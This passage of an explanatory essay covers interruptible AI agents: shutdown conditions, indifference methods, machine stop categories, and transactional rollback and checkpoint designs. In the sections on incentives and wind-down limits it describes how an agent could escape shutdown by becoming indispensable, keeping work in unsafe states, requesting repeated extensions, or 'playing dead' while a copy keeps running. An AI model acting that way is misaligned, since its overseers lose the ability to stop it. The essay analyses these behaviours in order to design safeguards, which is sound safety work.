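They prove that the expected value of U is then at least zero. Whenever shutting down would be better than carrying on, a vigilant person requests it and an obedient agent complies. In all other cases, carrying on is at least as good. So the person does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down, and caution means that always shutting down would have had an expected value of at least zero.

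Without caution, the agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the overseer of the database move thinks there is a 40% chance of a flaw and can only halt the agent immediately. Finishing has an expected value of 80 − 120 = −40 and halting is worth −50, so a vigilant overseer lets the agent finish, and the agent never has to disobey. The agent has met the first two conditions, but the shop can still expect to lose 40.

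Carey and Everitt's definition of caution requires only that shutdown isn't harmful on average. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, paraphrase it more strongly, as the condition that shutting down is never harmful. If a stop has a 10% chance of catching an agent in a state worth −50, and otherwise leaves something worth 10, its expected value is 4. The agent still meets Carey and Everitt's definition, even though one stop in ten does serious damage.

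There are two ways to make the condition stricter. Carey and Everitt assume that U already reflects any dislike of risk, so a person who greatly fears the bad outcome can value it far below −50. They also note that one can treat each moment of a longer task as a separate shutdown problem. The database agent then fails the test at hour 5, however safe it is to stop at other times. Even with rollback, the stop is worth −4, so it passes only if the overseer accepts losing an hour's work and sets the zero point to allow for it.

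To apply the condition directly, developers would need to know what the person values. Carey and Everitt point out that if developers knew this exactly, they could build an agent that pursued it, and shutdown instructions would be much less useful. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that reward an agent for keeping its effects small or reversible, which require less knowledge of anyone's values but don't guarantee caution.

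An agent under utility indifference plans as though it will never be stopped, so Carey and Everitt have to assume that stopping it is harmless whatever it does. They also discuss causal indifference, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, which makes an agent plan both for being stopped and for not being stopped, while ignoring its own influence on which one happens.

Suppose the database agent could use a safer method that takes 10 more units of effort. If nobody stops the agent, the original method yields 60 after subtracting effort and the safer one yields 50, so an agent that plans as though it won't be stopped chooses the original. Now suppose the agent gives equal weight to being stopped and to finishing, and its objective still counts the state of the shop after a stop. If it is stopped, the original method yields −50 and the safer one yields 0. The totals are 60 − 50 = 10 for the original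 method and 50 + 0 = 50 for the safer one, so this agent chooses the safer method.

### Stopping machines and stopping agents

Engineers have long distinguished between cutting the power to a machine and bringing it to rest. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists the three kinds of stop that the standard IEC 60204-1 defines. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the robot to rest in a controlled way and then removes power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest but leaves the power on.

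A machine can keep moving after its power is cut. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a coasting machine's way until it has stopped, because it could injure or kill them. A powered stop may be quicker as well as smoother, since a motor can act as a brake.

For emergencies, the standard allows only categories 0 and 1. According to the rule, as quoted in a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL, a risk assessment determines which of the two a machine uses, and the emergency stop must override all other functions in every mode. wenglor's *Stop Category* also rules out category 2 when there is danger. So even category 1, the gentler of the two, ends with the power off. Computers often stop programs in a similar way, by sending a request to close and then forcing the program to end if it is still running after a set time.

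The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state". The article doesn't define a safe state or limit how long the system may take to reach one, so providers still have to settle the points that matter most for the database move.

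OpenAI recommends that users always be able to start a graceful shutdown, and gives the example of an agent arranging a meeting for five people. If someone stops the agent after it has sent two invitations, two people may turn up to a meeting that nobody else knows about. OpenAI suggests that the agent prepare a script before it starts, to tell anyone already invited that it has stopped and the meeting may not happen. It acknowledges that more complicated jobs will need more complicated scripts, some of which may need a second agent to carry them out.

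A wind-down also gives the agent more time to do harm. Suppose the database agent has gone wrong and might use the hour of rollback to leak customer records, causing a loss of 1,000. Rolling back avoids a net loss of 46 compared with halting at once, so the overseer should allow it only if the chance of a leak is below about 4.6%. If the overseer suspects something worse than an honest mistake, halting at once may be better despite the damage. It would be safer still to cut off the agent's access immediately and have separate software do the rollback.

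### All-or-nothing transactions

Transactions are the standard way to avoid half-finished changes in a database. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction as a change that happens completely or not at all, follows the rules for a correct change, and survives later failures. For example, a bank transfer takes money from one account and adds it to another. If the computer crashes in between, the database restores the first account, so no money disappears.

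In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) extend this to language-model agents. An agent's changes take effect only after all the necessary steps and checks have succeeded. Otherwise, the system reverses whatever it can. Their own system treats each cycle of exploring data, running an analysis and checking the result as a separate transaction. It discards failed attempts and keeps them out of the agent's memory. They report a 10.6% improvement over the best existing agents on standard tests. Those tests didn't measure what happens when someone stops the agent, but the result suggests that this kind of protection need not make an agent worse at its job.

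Transactions remove the dip in the database example by keeping the value of stopping at zero until the last step, which turns an unsafe task into a completion-only one. But if developers put the whole ten-hour scanning job into a single transaction, a stop at hour 5 would throw away 50 pages of good text. The agent would lose 80 instead of 30, so the transaction would give it more reason to resist interruption. A transaction should therefore contain only the steps that are dangerous to separate.

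The database may also have to stop other programs from using the same records during a transaction. This is a minor problem for a bank transfer that lasts a fraction of a second, but a shop usually can't freeze its customer records for ten hours.

### Compensating actions

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes splitting a long job into a sequence of short transactions, called a saga, in which each transaction has a compensating transaction that offsets its effects. If the job can't continue, the system runs the compensating transactions for the steps it has completed. An agent that has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a rental car would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

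The order of the compensating steps can matter. In the database move, the shop's programs have to switch back to the old server before anyone deletes the copy on the new one. Customers may also have placed orders since the move, so the rollback has to copy those to the old server first.

*SagaLLM* (2025) applies this idea to language models. It describes an agent system that stores the inputs, results and reasoning for each step, so that the system can identify exactly what to reverse even if the agent that took the step is no longer available. The language model works out many of the details. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses ordinary software to record each action an agent takes and to reverse the actions if a failure can't be fixed. The software can look up which action reverses which, such as cancelling a flight after booking it.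 If nobody has supplied this information, it queries a language model.

In Perera and colleagues' hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, one at a time. The third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. Their system succeeded in two of three attempts, *SagaLLM* in one, and ordinary agents in none. With a stronger model, GPT-5.4, every system failed all three times. The samples are very small, but they suggest that neither a record of past actions nor a more capable model makes rollback reliable.

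A rollback procedure can itself cause runaway work. In another test, Perera and colleagues removed the usual limits on *SagaLLM* and had it schedule jobs after a machine had permanently broken down. It kept making new plans, carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions, and gave up only after using 5 million tokens.

Some actions can't be reversed. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray gave the examples of drilling a hole in metal and firing a missile. People can only try to make up for such actions afterwards. Stopping can also leave a customer slightly worse off than before if a refund comes with a cancellation fee. Perera and colleagues' software treats an action as having no side effects if the software can't find a way to reverse it, which could hide the very actions that make a task unsafe to stop.

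It is better to delay actions that nobody can reverse. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts an agent's actions by whether anyone can reverse them. In a holiday booking, it makes the reservations straight away, because it can cancel them, but holds back the confirmation email until the rest of the booking has succeeded. In a test with 500 emails that should never have gone out because the job had failed or changed, the system sent none. A method that relied on compensating actions sent 400, and one that returned to a saved checkpoint and tried again sent 200.

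The protection depends on correct labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately mislabelled the emails as reversible, their system sent 300 of the 500. The system also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both fail. If it sends one email and the second fails, the first has already gone, and the system can only report the problem to a person.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes classifying actions as fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible before the agent begins, and requiring explicit permission for irreversible ones. It also notes that undoing work becomes difficult when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's action may interfere with what another has built on it. *POLAR* (2026) scores each action's reversibility on a graded scale, so that people can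 examine the cost and side effects before the agent acts.

Such protection is still rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined gave their agents any way to roll back.

### Checkpoints and safe stages

A checkpoint is a saved state from which work can resume. Saving too seldom wastes work after a stop, and saving too often wastes time during the job. Suppose each save takes c hours, the agent saves every τ hours, and stops arrive at a rate of λ per hour. A stop loses half an interval of work on average, so the fraction of time wasted is roughly

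c/τ + λτ/2

The total time spent saving and repeating lost work is lowest when the agent saves at intervals of τ = √(2c/λ), where c is the time each save takes and λ is the average rate of stops. If a save takes three minutes and stops arrive once every ten hours on average, the agent should save once an hour. It then spends about 5% of its time saving and another 5% repeating lost work. The *Five-Plane* paper notes that saving a language-model agent's own state takes more storage and processing as the agent works with more text.

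Checkpoints protect work from loss, but they don't make it safe to stop. A checkpoint of the shop's system at hour 5 would preserve the mismatch between the two servers. Mohammadi and colleagues also point out that returning an agent to an earlier state does not unsend its emails or undo its bookings. In their test on customer-service tasks, with faults in 30% of the agent's actions, the checkpoint method did almost as well as their own, finishing 53% of tasks cleanly compared with 57%. It did much worse in the email test because retrying a job could send the same message again.

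The database agent could avoid most of the danger by moving a tenth of the customers at a time. The shop's programs would need to look up which server holds each customer's records, and this extra work would lengthen the whole move from ten hours to 12.5, or 75 minutes per batch. The penalty for effort would rise from 40 to 50, but each completed batch would be worth 10. The deepest dip would shrink from −50 to about −5, because only one batch would be in transition at a time and it could be rolled back in about six minutes.

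An agent stopped after five batches would lose 25, compared with 130 if it were stopped suddenly halfway through the original move. The staged move is safer and closer to an anytime task. But some jobs are harder to divide. A surgeon can't close the wound after every cut, and a driver can't split a lane change into separate stages.

### The incentive to keep work open

Whether an agent chooses safe stages depends on what its objective counts and on how people decide when to stop it. Suppose first that stops come regardless of the state of the work, and that any stop comes halfway through the job and takes effect at once. If nobody stops the agent, the single switch yields 60 after effort and the staged move yields 50. If someone does, the results are:

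| What the agent's objective counts, besides effort | Single switch, stopped halfway | Staged move, stopped halfway | Staged move is better if the chance of a stop is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work, partial work and damage | −70 | 25 | 9.5% |
| Finished work and damage | −70 | −25 | 18% |
| Finished work only | −20 | −25 | Never |

An agent that gets credit for partial work prefers to work in safe stages even when stops are fairly rare. If its objective counts damage but not partial work, stops have to be about twice as likely before it prefers stages. If its objective counts only finished work, stages are never worth the extra effort to the agent, however dangerous the alternative is for others.

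Now suppose that the overseer has a reason to stop the agent 30% of the time, but may hold back if stopping would do damage. An agent that counts partial work and damage can expect 42.5 from the staged move, because the overseer has no reason to hesitate between batches. It could expect only 21 from the single switch if the overseer also carried out every stop there, but about 52 if the overseer carried out only one in five. In that case, the agent does better with the method that is dangerous to interrupt.

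The agent does equally well with either method when the overseer carries out about 45% of the stops. Below that rate, it gains by leaving work unfinished. It might begin the dangerous part of the job early, delay finishing it for as long as possible, or start another risky job before finishing the last one. This is Carey and Everitt's indispensable agent, and it can do all of this while obeying every stop request it receives.

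The agent would not have to plan this. If overseers stopped agents less often when their work was in a dangerous state, agents whose work happened to be in that state more often would finish more jobs. Training that rewards finished jobs would then make the habit more common. The arithmetic shows that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show whether current agents respond to it.

A good rollback procedure weakens the incentive by giving the overseer less reason to hesitate. Suppose every stop now includes a one-hour rollback, and the overseer carries out every stop. The single switch is then worth about 35 to the agent, less than the 42.5 it can expect from safe stages. The rollback protects the shop and prevents an agent from reducing its chance of being stopped by making a stop more harmful.

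### Why a wind-down needs a fixed limit

If the database agent could decide how much time it needed, then at hour 5 it would have good reason to ask for five more hours. It could then finish the move and gain 80, instead of losing 4 by rolling back. Its claim to need the time would be partly true, since finishing the move would also bring the shop to a safe state.

Asking for one hour at a time could work just as well. Suppose each extra hour carries a 2% chance of harm valued at −1,000, for an expected loss of 20. If stopping now would lose 50 and the overseer expects the work to be safe after one more hour, waiting looks better every time. After five such extensions, the expected loss would be about 96, almost twice what the overseer was trying to avoid. Setting a limit in advance prevents a series of delays that each seem reasonable from adding up to permission to finish.

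Besides setting a time limit, the wind-down procedure has to specify what the agent does with the time, such as restoring the old connections, and forbid any other work. The porting agent at hour 9 needs only one more hour to finish, so a one-hour wind-down with no other restriction would let it complete the job and gain 96. If the overseer stopped the work because the program would be harmful, letting the agent finish would defeat the purpose of stopping it.

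The agent shouldn't choose that procedure when it is told to stop, because the procedure that best serves its goal may be the slowest one or the one that comes closest to finishing the task. OpenAI suggests that agents prepare their own fallback scripts, which is safer if someone checks the script before the work starts and separate software runs it. In Mohammadi and colleagues' design, the agent chooses its actions, but other software decides which of them belong together and when they become final. *POLAR* describes another system, STRATUS, which uses a separate agent to reverse actions.

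The limit also has to apply before anyone asks for a stop. If rollback takes three hours and the limit is one hour, the machine will still lose power in an unsafe state. Developers could forbid the agent from entering any state that it can't leave safely within the limit. The database agent could begin switching programs over, because it can reverse the switch in an hour, but it would need permission before deleting the old database. If the agent will be unable to reach a safe state in time at some point, such as in the middle of an operation, people have to decide before the work begins whether to accept that risk.

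The time people spend deciding whether to stop an agent also adds to how long it can keep running. According to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026), OpenAI told members of the US Congress in September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert about severe misalignment before a shutdown. If an agent kept working during such a check and then had an hour to wind down, it could be active for 90 minutes after the first alert.

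Something other than the agent also has to confirm that it has stopped. Gunter and colleagues model shutdown as reaching one of a set of safe states that the agent can't leave, and people can define these to include only harmless shutdowns. They prove that if the environment changes by a small enough amount, the upper limit on the average time a nearly optimal agent takes to reach a safe state rises by only one step. The result fails if the agent can "play dead" by entering a state that looks almost exactly like a safe one but that it can leave. An agent would be playing dead if it reported a completed rollback while a copy of it kept running elsewhere. A category 1 stop deals with the same problem in a machine by cutting the power at the end, whether or not the controlled stop went as planned.
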